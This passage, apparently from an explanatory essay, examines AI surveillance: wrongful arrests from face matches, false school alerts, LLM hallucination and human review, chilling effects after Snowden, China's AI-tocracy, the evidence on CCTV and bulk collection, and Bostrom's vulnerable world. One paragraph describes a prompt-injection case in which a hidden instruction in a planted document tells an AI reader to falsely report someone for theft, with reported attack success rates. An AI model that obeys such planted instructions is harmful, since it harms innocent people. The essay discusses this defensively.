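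But the police in London were comparing faces with photographs of particular people, and each face either belonged to the person in the photograph or didn't. A system that looks for intentions, such as planning an attack, has no reference photograph to compare against and is unlikely to reach anything close to that rate.

### Wrongful arrests

Police in the United States have repeatedly arrested the wrong person after a face match. In Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to entice a child out of a restaurant, and facial recognition software linked the suspect's picture to Robert Dillon. Dillon said he had been over 300 miles away that day, but the match was the key evidence against his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*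 (2026) alleges that when police applied for a warrant, they also concealed evidence that he could not have done it.

Others have spent far longer in jail. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, was held for about six months after software linked her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). Bank records helped clear her, and police acknowledged errors in the investigation (Lacsina, *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*). Kimberlee Williams also spent six months in jail, in Maryland, before prosecutors dropped the last charges in 2021. The ACLU of Georgia reports that she lost her job because of the arrest.

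Officers in the Williams case said they had verified the match by eye. Looking at the same picture again is a weak check because face recognition software selects people who resemble the suspect, as Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) points out. An innocent person on the software's list will therefore usually look right to an officer too. A witness who picks the same person from a photo line-up may be responding to the same resemblance.

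The ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests by June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine as of March and attributes such errors as much to people as to machines. Most of those arrested were Black, although Dillon is white, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

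Neither count measures how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest. Cases usually become public through lawsuits or journalists, and someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge may never learn that software suggested their name. Police departments also don't publish the total number of searches, so there is no reliable total to divide the arrests by.

### False alerts from schools and online services

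Some of the best figures on text scanning come from a school district in Lawrence, Kansas. The Associated Press obtained records showing that Gaggle, the school monitoring company, had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms over homework. Gaggle's own reviewers had already let these alerts through. A precision of about a third is still much better than 1%, partly because distress among teenagers is far more common than terrorism.

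One false alert can do serious harm. The Associated Press described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose classmates had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, and the school's monitoring software flagged it. Police arrested her, and she spent the night in a cell.

OpenAI has not said how many of its referrals to police were mistaken, so there are no comparable figures for chatbots. Reports of child sexual abuse material give a rough idea of how often large-scale scanning raises false alarms. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 such reports from the US clearinghouse in 2024 and found that nearly half did not concern a crime under German law. Some of those may have been reasonable reports of material that is illegal elsewhere, so the share of mistakes is probably lower.

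### Errors particular to language models

LLMs can reduce false alarms by reading context, as with the customer's letter that Maya copied out. They also make mistakes that older software doesn't.

The most serious error in a profile is an invented fact. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that, without web search, its o3 model made up answers to 33% of the questions in a test about public figures, and the smaller o4-mini to 48%. Newer models with search should do better, but fewer web pages are available to check an answer about a private individual.

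False claims are harder to notice when they are mixed with true ones. In 2025 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had described him as convicted of murdering two of his sons. The story was false, but an official who checked the home town it gave, or the number and sex of his children, would have found those details correct.

Models can also name a person despite evidence against the match. When Lermen and colleagues had an agent identify scientists from anonymised interviews, two of the eleven people it named had academic profiles that contradicted the transcripts.

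Irony, quotation and slang also cause errors. In a 2025 study, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes tested seven AI systems used to detect hate speech on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Some treated nearly any sentence containing a slur as hateful, even a positive one, while others took account of the context. Whether a system flags someone can therefore depend on which supplier the watcher chose.

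Nobody can measure a search's false positive rate until somebody defines what counts as a match. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) describes US screening of visa applicants' posts for signs of "extremist" rhetoric, a term whose meaning was unclear.

Finally, other people can plant text for a model to find. Someone with a grudge could email a colleague a document containing an invisible instruction for any AI reading it to report the recipient for theft. Anthropic found in August 2025 that hidden instructions took control of its browser agent in 23.6% of test attacks without special defences and in 11.2% with them. By November, the rate for a newer model was about 1%. But a model that ignores hidden instructions may still treat forged evidence as real, such as a fake message in which someone appears to confess.

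### How well people catch the machine's mistakes

Organisations usually answer these concerns by promising that a human will review each result. When the result is a face match, the reviewer may be less accurate than the software. Grother considers software far better than people at comparing photographs of strangers, especially when the people are tired or untrained. People can do better than software with faces they know well, with twins, or when a small feature rules out a match.

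In 2015, David White and colleagues tested how well people do this task, using software that screens Australian passport applications. Participants looked for a person in a list of similar faces chosen by the software. When the person was an adult, they made errors on more than half of the lists. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better, so training and selection can help.

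Reviewers also tend to trust the machine. For a 2019 report, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six London police trials of live face recognition. Officers could reject any match and rejected 16 of 42, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person. A small randomised trial in 2025 found a similar effect with LLMs. Doctors who received ChatGPT advice with some planted errors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice had no planted errors scored 85%.

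Police don't always follow rules against relying on a face recognition match alone. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on 23 US police departments with detailed records of their face recognition use. Fifteen had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

Reviewers can make the opposite error, missing real attackers, when nearly every alert is false. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, as in a baggage check. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the worked example, too, only about 1% of the people on the list are attackers. A reviewer might therefore clear most of the innocent people but also hundreds of real attackers.

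A correct review is also useless if nobody acts on it. In October 2025, software at a high school near Baltimore mistook a teenager's bag of crisps for a gun. Security staff checked the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't notice the cancellation and called for help. Armed police handcuffed the boy.

Human reviewers are more likely to catch errors when they have other evidence, enough time and permission to disagree with the system. An organisation can test its reviewers by adding known false matches to their queue and counting how many they approve.

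### Finding out and appealing

People can't challenge a flag they don't know about. A person who is arrested at least learns that something has gone wrong, but someone who loses a job interview or gets extra questions at an airport may never connect it with a mistaken record. Even a defendant may not learn that software was involved, because police can record a face match as a tip or an officer's identification.

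Judges also need to know how police identified a suspect. In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio alleges that department policy allowed police to use matches only as leads. In November a federal judge let the case continue, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also saw good reason to think the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial.

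A lawsuit can compensate someone years later, but it does little for a person in jail now. To challenge a face match, a defendant needs the original image and the software's full list of candidates with their scores. If five candidates have similar scores, the match is much weaker evidence than it appears when police put forward a single name. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to hand over this kind of information. Under a 2024 settlement with the ACLU, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up.

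A private company may keep someone's account closed even after police have cleared them. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Someone in his position needs a reviewer who can overturn the first decision, and a correction sent to every organisation that received the report.

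### What greater accuracy would not solve

The London figures show that a narrow search with a strict threshold can already produce few false alarms, and better models will misread fewer jokes. But as errors become rarer, the remaining ones may be harder to contest, because an officer who has seen 200 correct matches in a row has little reason to doubt the next one.

Accuracy also doesn't protect people when a system is used for a bad purpose. When a police officer uses plate readers to follow a former partner, a correct reading makes the abuse easier. In Xinjiang, the platform could correctly flag someone for leaving their home area without permission, and that person could end up in a camp. A system that correctly identified every protester would have no false positives by its operator's definition, but it might make people more afraid to protest than a system that often made mistakes.

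## What surveillance does to behaviour and to political power

Surveillance can change behaviour without flagging anyone. Someone who expects cameras to identify everyone at a protest may stay at home. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or acts because they fear being watched or punished. The US Supreme Court made the idea prominent in the 1950s and 1960s, when it struck down overreaching anti-communist laws. Chilling effects are hard to measure because the evidence consists of things people didn't do.

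### From the panopticon to Penney's four factors

In 1791 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a prison he called the panopticon, with a ring of cells around a central tower. An inspector in the tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners can't see the inspector. They never know when he is looking, so they have to behave as if he always is. The French philosopher Michel Foucault turned this into a general account of power in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), arguing that people who think they might be watched begin to police themselves.

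Bentham's prison relies on inmates believing they might be watched, because one inspector can't watch hundreds of cells at once. An AI system can actually read every message. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) describes another source of anxiety, that AI may misread people's emotions. The girl in Tennessee whose joke led to a night in a cell had good reason to feel that anxiety afterwards.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar at York University in Toronto, offers a broader theory in his book *Chilling Effects* (2025). Lawyers usually explain chilling effects by deterrence. A person learns of a vague law, weighs the risk of punishment and decides to keep quiet. In an interview published by Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney says that people also conform without deciding to, because our ancestors were safer inside a group than outside it. He names four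 factors that strengthen the effect:

- **Observation.** People who know they have an audience tend to follow the norms of the group they identify with.
- **Uncertainty.** They hold back more when they don't know what the rules are or what happens to their data.
- **Personalisation.** A threat to a particular person or group has more effect than general awareness of mass surveillance.
- **Power and authority.** A watcher who can do more harm causes more caution.

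Penney says that these factors add to one another. His example is a US immigration officer who tells a protester that they are now in a database of protesters. The remark combines all four factors and can work even if the database doesn't exist.

In *Book review*, Chen (2026) compares conformity to a queue at a bus stop, which people join although no law requires it. The theory explains why people might avoid reading something that nobody has ever been punished for reading, but it is hard to disprove. Penney says that people who identify with an abusive online group may become more abusive under observation, because abuse is the group's norm. If both politeness and abuse count as conformity, a researcher has to establish which group people identify with before testing the prediction.

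A simple model of deterrence compares the value of speaking out with the expected punishment. Suppose someone values speaking out at *b*, would lose *s* if punished, and has a probability *p* of being detected. They will speak out if *b* > *ps*. With *b* = 3 and *s* = 10, they will speak out while the chance of detection is below 30%. If detection is certain, only people who value speaking out more than they fear the punishment will do it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) reaches a similar result with a fuller model. Under perfect surveillance, bold people defy the authorities and everyone else censors themselves completely, regardless of how strongly any of them disagree. The model also predicts more self-censorship in Russia than in China, other things being equal, though nobody has confirmed this by measurement. The predicted difference arises because Russia's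 newer filtering system monitors internet traffic more closely.

### What people read and searched for after Snowden

The Snowden disclosures of June 2013 gave researchers a natural experiment, because the public suddenly learned about surveillance that had been going on for years.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, chosen from a list of terrorism-related terms that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them.

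He left out the article on Hamas because two conflicts in Gaza had sent its readership soaring. Views of the other 47 articles dropped immediately by 24% and then kept falling by about 26,000 a month, after having grown by about 41,000 a month. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% that June, which leaves about 10 percentage points of the drop to attribute to the disclosures.

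Penney also compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles with articles on less sensitive subjects. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26%, those of articles on domestic security agencies by 19%, and those of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges, by 2%. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the second was not much smaller. Correcting for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last makes the comparison more convincing, with falls of 25% for the sensitive articles and 7% for those on security agencies.

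The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the study's care but points out that it counted only desktop page views while readers were moving to phones. That shift could account for some of the long decline, but it poorly explains a sudden drop in one month, and the articles on security agencies showed no similar change in trend. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may also have contributed to the drop by sending extra readers to articles about bombs just before the disclosures. Penney acknowledges that he couldn't tell which countries the readers were in or whether they found the same information elsewhere.

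*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, tracked Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries during 2013. Almost 6,000 people rated how likely each term was to cause trouble. After Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance in June 2013, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10%. Searches for terms that might only cause trouble with a friend showed no clear fall in the United States, but they fell in the other countries. The same test, run as if the revelations had come in June 2012, found no effect, so the time of year is unlikely to explain the result.

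The size of that effect is less certain than its existence. Penney cites the Google study's figure as 5%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), which discussed an earlier version of the study, reported a small change in the United States and none elsewhere, and called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Google publishes only an index of each term's popularity, so nobody outside the company can say how many searches were missing.

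Sören Preibusch found much less change in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*. He used data from Microsoft's Bing search engine and other sources from May 2013 to January 2014. Use of Tor, a system that hides what people do online, rose by at most 10%, and only between the third and fifth weeks. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4% in the first week and then fell below their earlier level. The birth of Prince George that July attracted far more searches than the surveillance did.

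These results are compatible, because Preibusch measured whether people took an interest in privacy and protected themselves. Tor takes some effort to install and use, but avoiding a search for "dirty bomb" takes none. The disclosures probably did reduce reading and searching on the most sensitive subjects, perhaps by 5% to 25%, while most people's habits hardly changed. The reduction seems to have lasted for months, and Penney suggests that it may be permanent, but his data end after 14 months.

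A later study with a similar design, *The Chilling Effects of Dobbs* (Penney, Citron and Shore Ingber, 2025), examined the US Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. Many people worried that prosecutors would use data from period-tracking apps, and the study found that Wikipedia views and Google searches about these apps declined after the ruling. Yet according to Ohio State University's *Fertility tracking has increased in some states post-Dobbs*, the share of surveyed women who used fertility trackers grew to almost half in the following year. The survey questioned different women before and after the ruling, so some users may still have deleted their apps. Even so, a fall in searches about something doesn't prove that people are doing less of it.

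### Surveys and experiments

How many people say they hold back because of surveillance depends heavily on whom researchers ask. In a November 2013 survey of American writers by the organisation PEN, 28% of those who replied said they had censored themselves because of the disclosures. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed the government was monitoring them, but 89.1% said they had not changed what they did online. Surveys may also miss people who hide their caution or don't notice it.

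Pupils report stronger effects. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 58% of pupils said they didn't share their true thoughts online because someone might be monitoring them, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. Schools want some of that caution, but it may also keep pupils from looking up depression or sexuality.

In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) asked American internet users how they would react to several hypothetical situations. Government surveillance and legal threats sent to them personally had the largest effects, which fits his later emphasis on authority and personalisation. The study is limited because people may not act as they predict.

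In an experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants about government surveillance before showing them a Facebook post about US air strikes. Among those who thought surveillance was justified, people who had received the reminder were less willing to voice an opinion they believed to be unpopular, which suggests that surveillance can inhibit people who support it.

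Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, compared monitoring by software with monitoring by people in four experiments with between 107 and 814 participants. People under algorithmic surveillance felt they had less autonomy, and in two of the experiments they did worse at generating ideas. In two they also said they were more likely to resist, contrary to what a theory of conformity would predict. Telling them that the monitoring was meant to help them develop reduced both effects on autonomy and resistance. These experiments don't show how AI surveillance by a government affects political speech, because participants who imagined working in a call centre faced no risk of arrest and could say they would resist without consequences.

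The best evidence of lasting harm comes from East Germany. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring counties where the Stasi, the secret police, had kept different numbers of informants. Long after reunification, people in counties that had had more informants trusted each other and public institutions less and had lower incomes. But East Germans were afraid of being betrayed by a colleague or neighbour. Surveillance by software may damage trust between people less, though it could damage their trust in institutions more.

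US courts have given such effects little weight. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough to let people sue over the Army's domestic surveillance programme. It rejected a challenge to NSA surveillance on similar grounds in February 2013, four months before the Snowden disclosures. Penney argues that courts should now recognise the harm because researchers can measure it. His data are better evidence than a plaintiff's account of their own fear, but they show a change across many readers and can't show which ones were affected.

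### Whether perfect enforcement would stop moral change

In July 2026 Penney and Bruce Schneier applied these ideas to law enforcement in Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*. They describe a future system that detects every offence, even littering or jaywalking, adds it to the person's official record and fines them on the spot. They quote Larry Ellison of the technology company Oracle, who seems to welcome the prospect: "Citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting."

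Penney and Schneier mainly fear that such a system would stop moral change. They say that most people once considered same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use immoral, and both were illegal. Most people then came to see them as moral while they were still illegal, and finally they became legal. Opinion changed partly because some people broke the law and let others see that no harm came of it. If surveillance catches these people or frightens them into obedience, the public never sees their example. Penney and Schneier conclude that social progress then "becomes impossible".

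One reply is that legislators can change a law before most people approve of the conduct. Parliament legalised sex between men over 21 in private in England and Wales in 1967, and twenty years later 64% of people in the British Social Attitudes survey still said same-sex relations were always wrong. But the reform owed something to lawbreakers. The Wolfenden Committee, which recommended it in 1957, heard from three gay men. One was Peter Wildeblood, a journalist who had gone to prison. The other two, an eye surgeon and a museum director, could speak as respected professionals because the police had never caught them.

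People can also learn from places with different laws. France stopped punishing sex between men in 1791, so the English could have observed the results there for well over a century. Perfect enforcement in one country wouldn't remove evidence from other countries, although that evidence is less persuasive than the experience of a friend or a brother.

Another reply is that officials can choose not to enforce a law even if they detect every offence. In the United States, Colorado and Washington voted to legalise marijuana in 2012, while federal law still banned it. In 2013 the Justice Department told prosecutors that they should generally leave people who followed state rules alone, which let the states try legal sales while others watched. But in 2018 a new attorney general withdrew the guidance. With complete records, a less tolerant government could prosecute everyone who had relied on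 its predecessor's restraint, and those people would know they were at risk even if it never did.

Strict enforcement may also turn people against a law. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew of no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. A city that fined every jaywalker would probably soon change its jaywalking rules, because nearly everyone would be fined. A law that affects only a small and unpopular minority wouldn't provoke the same reaction, and those are the people Penney and Schneier are worried about.

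Laws can change through argument, public anger and the example of other countries, so it is too strong to call such change impossible. But surveillance could slow that change, and minorities would depend much more on the tolerance of whoever controls the records.

### Fewer officials who can refuse

Repression takes a lot of labour. By 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and perhaps 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or one watcher for every 60 people. The same ratio in the United States today would require five to six million watchers. Even so, this older kind of surveillance produced dossiers on only a little more than a third of the population, according to *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017).

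A government that relies on many people to carry out its orders has to worry about whether they will obey. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, published on Windows on Theory, OpenAI computer scientist Boaz Barak, giving his own views, argues that AI could remove this check. He reasons that AI agents loyal to whoever trains or prompts them would not leak, blow the whistle or refuse an illegal order. For example, he says, the leaders of a US tax agency staffed by AI could investigate large numbers of their political enemies.

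In a similar case in 1972, the White House gave the head of the tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate. Walters refused, with the support of the Treasury secretary, and locked the list in a safe. He could see what the list was for because he had all the names and knew the politics. Barak points out that even a well-intentioned AI agent might not realise it was auditing someone for political reasons. The agent may see only one taxpayer's file, without the news that a human official would read outside work.

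AI could replace informants too. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that spend months building a posting history, join the private chat groups of people organising protests and collect their plans. Current models can already hold conversations of this kind. A human infiltrator, by contrast, might come to sympathise with the group, or later regret the work and talk to a journalist.

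The check would not disappear completely, because somebody still has to make the arrests. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces held back. Barak rightly says that governments need no robots because they already have police and soldiers, but those police and soldiers still have to obey. AI may make obedience easier by giving an officer a name and an address without the reason. It might also increase the need for officers. The platform in Xinjiang produced thousands of names for police to investigate each week, and Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that the region advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in about a year from 2016.

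Developers could also train models to refuse to help with political persecution, as Barak hopes. But a government would need only a few engineers to retrain an open-weight model. So AI probably reduces both the number of people who must cooperate in an abuse and how much each of them knows, which makes refusal less likely to stop it. Barak notes that people could also use AI to inspect officials' work on a larger scale. For example, an independent investigator could search every audit for signs that its target was chosen for political reasons, provided the agency kept accurate logs and shared them.

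### Face recognition and unrest in China

Some evidence suggests that AI surveillance helps governments suppress protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. Local authorities bought more face recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

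It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because places with more unrest also bought more. To get round this, the economists used the weather, which affects how common protests are but which officials can't control. In areas that had already bought a lot of face recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software in the following two years, including products for commercial customers.

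The study has two main weaknesses. News reports miss many protests, and a government that tightens surveillance may also tighten censorship, so some of the apparent fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting. Areas that bought face recognition may also have adopted other methods of control. The weather comparison makes it likely that something about those areas reduced protest, but it can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of those other methods.

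Xu Xu (2021) found a related pattern in an earlier generation of Chinese surveillance systems. As counties adopted these systems, they arrested more political activists and spent more on security, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its opponents has to keep the whole population fairly content, but once it can identify them, arresting them may be cheaper.

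In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and his colleagues counted 201 Chinese deals to export face recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy from China, especially in years of unrest, but showed no such preference for American AI. The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. That doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, because a government that is becoming more repressive has its own reasons to buy it.

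### Surveillance states that unrest took by surprise

East Germany collapsed despite the Stasi's files. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1991 that people under a repressive government hide their real opinions, so neither the rulers nor the opposition can tell how many would join a revolt. Once a few thousand marched safely, others discovered that they were not alone in opposing the government. On this account, a chilling effect also harms those doing the surveillance, because frightened people give them misleading data.

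China had hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras in November 2022, when protests against its Covid restrictions broke out in many cities within days of a deadly fire in Ürümqi. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but police used phone location data and cameras to find participants afterwards, and some were punished. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

AI might reduce Kuran's problem by detecting discontent in private messages, purchases and movements, which are harder to disguise than public statements. But a model trained on quiet years has few examples of revolt to learn from. A sudden event such as a fire can also make people act on opinions they have held for years, and no record contains the event before it happens.

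### Public indifference and watching the officials

Surveillance has rarely done serious political damage to governments in democracies. In a Pew survey in July 2013, 50% of Americans approved of the NSA programmes and 44% disapproved. By January 2014, 53% disapproved. Congress later ended the bulk collection of phone records, but Ball thinks that "the world largely shrugged". He adds that life in London goes on largely unchanged despite its cameras.

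This indifference is evidence against the claim that any surveillance will silence a society. It is weaker evidence about AI surveillance, because the recordings people learned to ignore were mostly ones that nobody had time to examine. If software reads everything and people hear of neighbours getting into trouble as a result, they may stop being indifferent. But by then they may be used to the cameras and find them difficult to remove.

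Citizens can use the same tools on officials. In May 2020 a teenager's phone video showed a Minneapolis police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck, after the police had described his death as a "medical incident". AI can go further by identifying officers. In 2025 Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, told Politico that his group had used AI to reconstruct the faces of masked US immigration officers and identified at least 20 of them. The method is risky because the software has to estimate the covered part of a face, and an error could send angry strangers to the home of someone who has never worked for the agency.

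Watching officials doesn't always change how they behave. In Washington, DC, David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock (2019) studied more than 2,000 police officers, some chosen at random to wear cameras, and found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints from the public. Penney's theory suggests this may be because the person watching had little power over the officer. The Minneapolis video led to a murder conviction because prosecutors and a jury acted on it. Where courts and prosecutors answer to the government, citizens can record an abuse and even name the officer, but they can't make anyone punish it.

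## The case for monitoring, and designs that reveal less

Many people who run surveillance systems want to stop thefts, attacks or child abuse, and some monitoring helps them do so. How much it helps depends on the crime and on what the system collects.

### Cameras and crime

Eric Piza and colleagues pooled 40 years of research in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (2019). Crime fell by about 13% in places that had installed cameras, relative to places that hadn't. The fall was largest in car parks, at 37%, and was about 12% in residential areas. The review found no clear effect on violent crime, perhaps because car thieves have more time to notice a camera than people in a drunken fight do.

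The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Surveillance for Crime Prevention* notes that cameras worked better when staff watched the screens than when the cameras only recorded, and that they also worked better alongside other measures. The first finding supports AI monitoring, since a model can watch every screen cheaply. But the review predates video search by language models, so it can't show that they would do as well as staff.

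Footage also helps solve crimes. Matthew Ashby (2017) studied 251,195 crimes on Britain's railways and found that investigators judged footage useful in 29% of them, or 65% of those where it was available. These rates are more informative than Flock's count of investigations it "aided", although stations have more cameras than most places. Neither study gives a reason to identify everyone who passes a camera. A car park, for example, can keep its recordings for a month and look at them only after a theft.

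### Bulk phone records and terrorism

The evidence that mass collection prevents terrorism is much weaker. After the September 2001 attacks, the NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, which showed who called whom, when and for how long. When the Snowden disclosures exposed the programme, officials listed 54 cases in which NSA surveillance had helped, 12 of them involving the phone records.

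The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to secret files, examined those 12 for a report in January 2014. It found none in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The records had helped identify one unknown suspect, in the case of the $8,500 donation to al-Shabab, but the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

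In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested them. The board reported in 2020 that this version cost $100 million over four years and twice gave the FBI information it didn't already have. One of those tips led to a new investigation.

The board was far more positive about Section 702, under which agencies choose foreign targets. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed in 2014, surveillance under Section 702 had first alerted the government to an unknown suspect or plot. Schneier and Cohn complain that the government has never published a full analysis of what mass surveillance costs and achieves. The board's reports come closest, and they favour targeted surveillance.

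Software could already search phone records in 2001, so a shortage of analysts doesn't explain why those records produced so little. A supporter of bulk collection could argue, perhaps correctly, that agencies had too few analysts for recorded conversations and that AI would now fix this.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Luckily, real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

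His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

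Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

He thinks more than one person in a million may belong to the destructive few, which today would mean over 8,000 people. Punishment wouldn't deter them. If they could get the materials anywhere, a state would have to notice their preparations and intervene in time.

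Bostrom illustrates what this might take with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Both AI and people monitor the officers.

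Bostrom calculates that this would take less than 1% of world GDP if it cost $140 per person per year. It might save money by nearly eliminating many crimes. At the prices given earlier, reading one frame every ten seconds would cost about $315 per person per year and processing continuous audio about $237, for a total roughly four times his figure. If prices kept falling 1.9-fold a year, the total would reach $140 in just over two years. But that covers only the AI's processing for one camera, and ten seconds between frames might be too long to stop an attack.

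### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He writes that he says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance in his paper because they are already well known. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, quotes him conceding "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if one person could cause a pandemic that kills billions. The paper's conclusion is conditional, but the condition is somewhat broader and covers any invention that makes mass destruction easy for individuals.

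*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions Bostrom's assumptions, arguing that few people want a global catastrophe and that we need not take continued technological development for granted. The first point is weaker than it seems, because even if only one person in 100 million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 80 such people. Whether the world could survive them would depend on how easy the weapon was to make.

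A more serious objection is that whoever controls the tags could abuse them. Software that can recognise someone building a bomb can also recognise someone organising a strike, and the officers' supervisors might want to use it for that. Bostrom himself warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

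The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian states have tended to soften when new leaders lost faith in the system or saw that freer countries were doing better. Surveillance could help a ruler choose loyal successors, and a world government would leave no freer country for comparison, so a tyranny with both might last as long as the technology did.

A rough formula compares the benefit of building the system in advance with the risk. Let *v* be the chance that a black ball appears, *r* the share of that danger that surveillance would remove, *q* the chance that surveillance leads to lasting tyranny, and *k* how bad that tyranny would be compared with devastation. The system is worth building only if *vr* > *kq*. If *v* is 10%, *r* is 50% and the two disasters are equally bad, the chance of tyranny must be below 5%. Nobody can estimate these numbers well. Waiting for clearer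 signs of danger would help, but Bostrom warns that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the dangerous technology does.

Narrower controls carry far less risk of tyranny. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in some biology labs and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. He is right that such controls can't work when the ingredients are everywhere, as in his bomb example, but nobody has found a weapon of that kind. For dangers people can already describe, such as engineered viruses, controlling a few materials and machines is a much better first step than watching everyone.

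### Whether a machine can invade privacy

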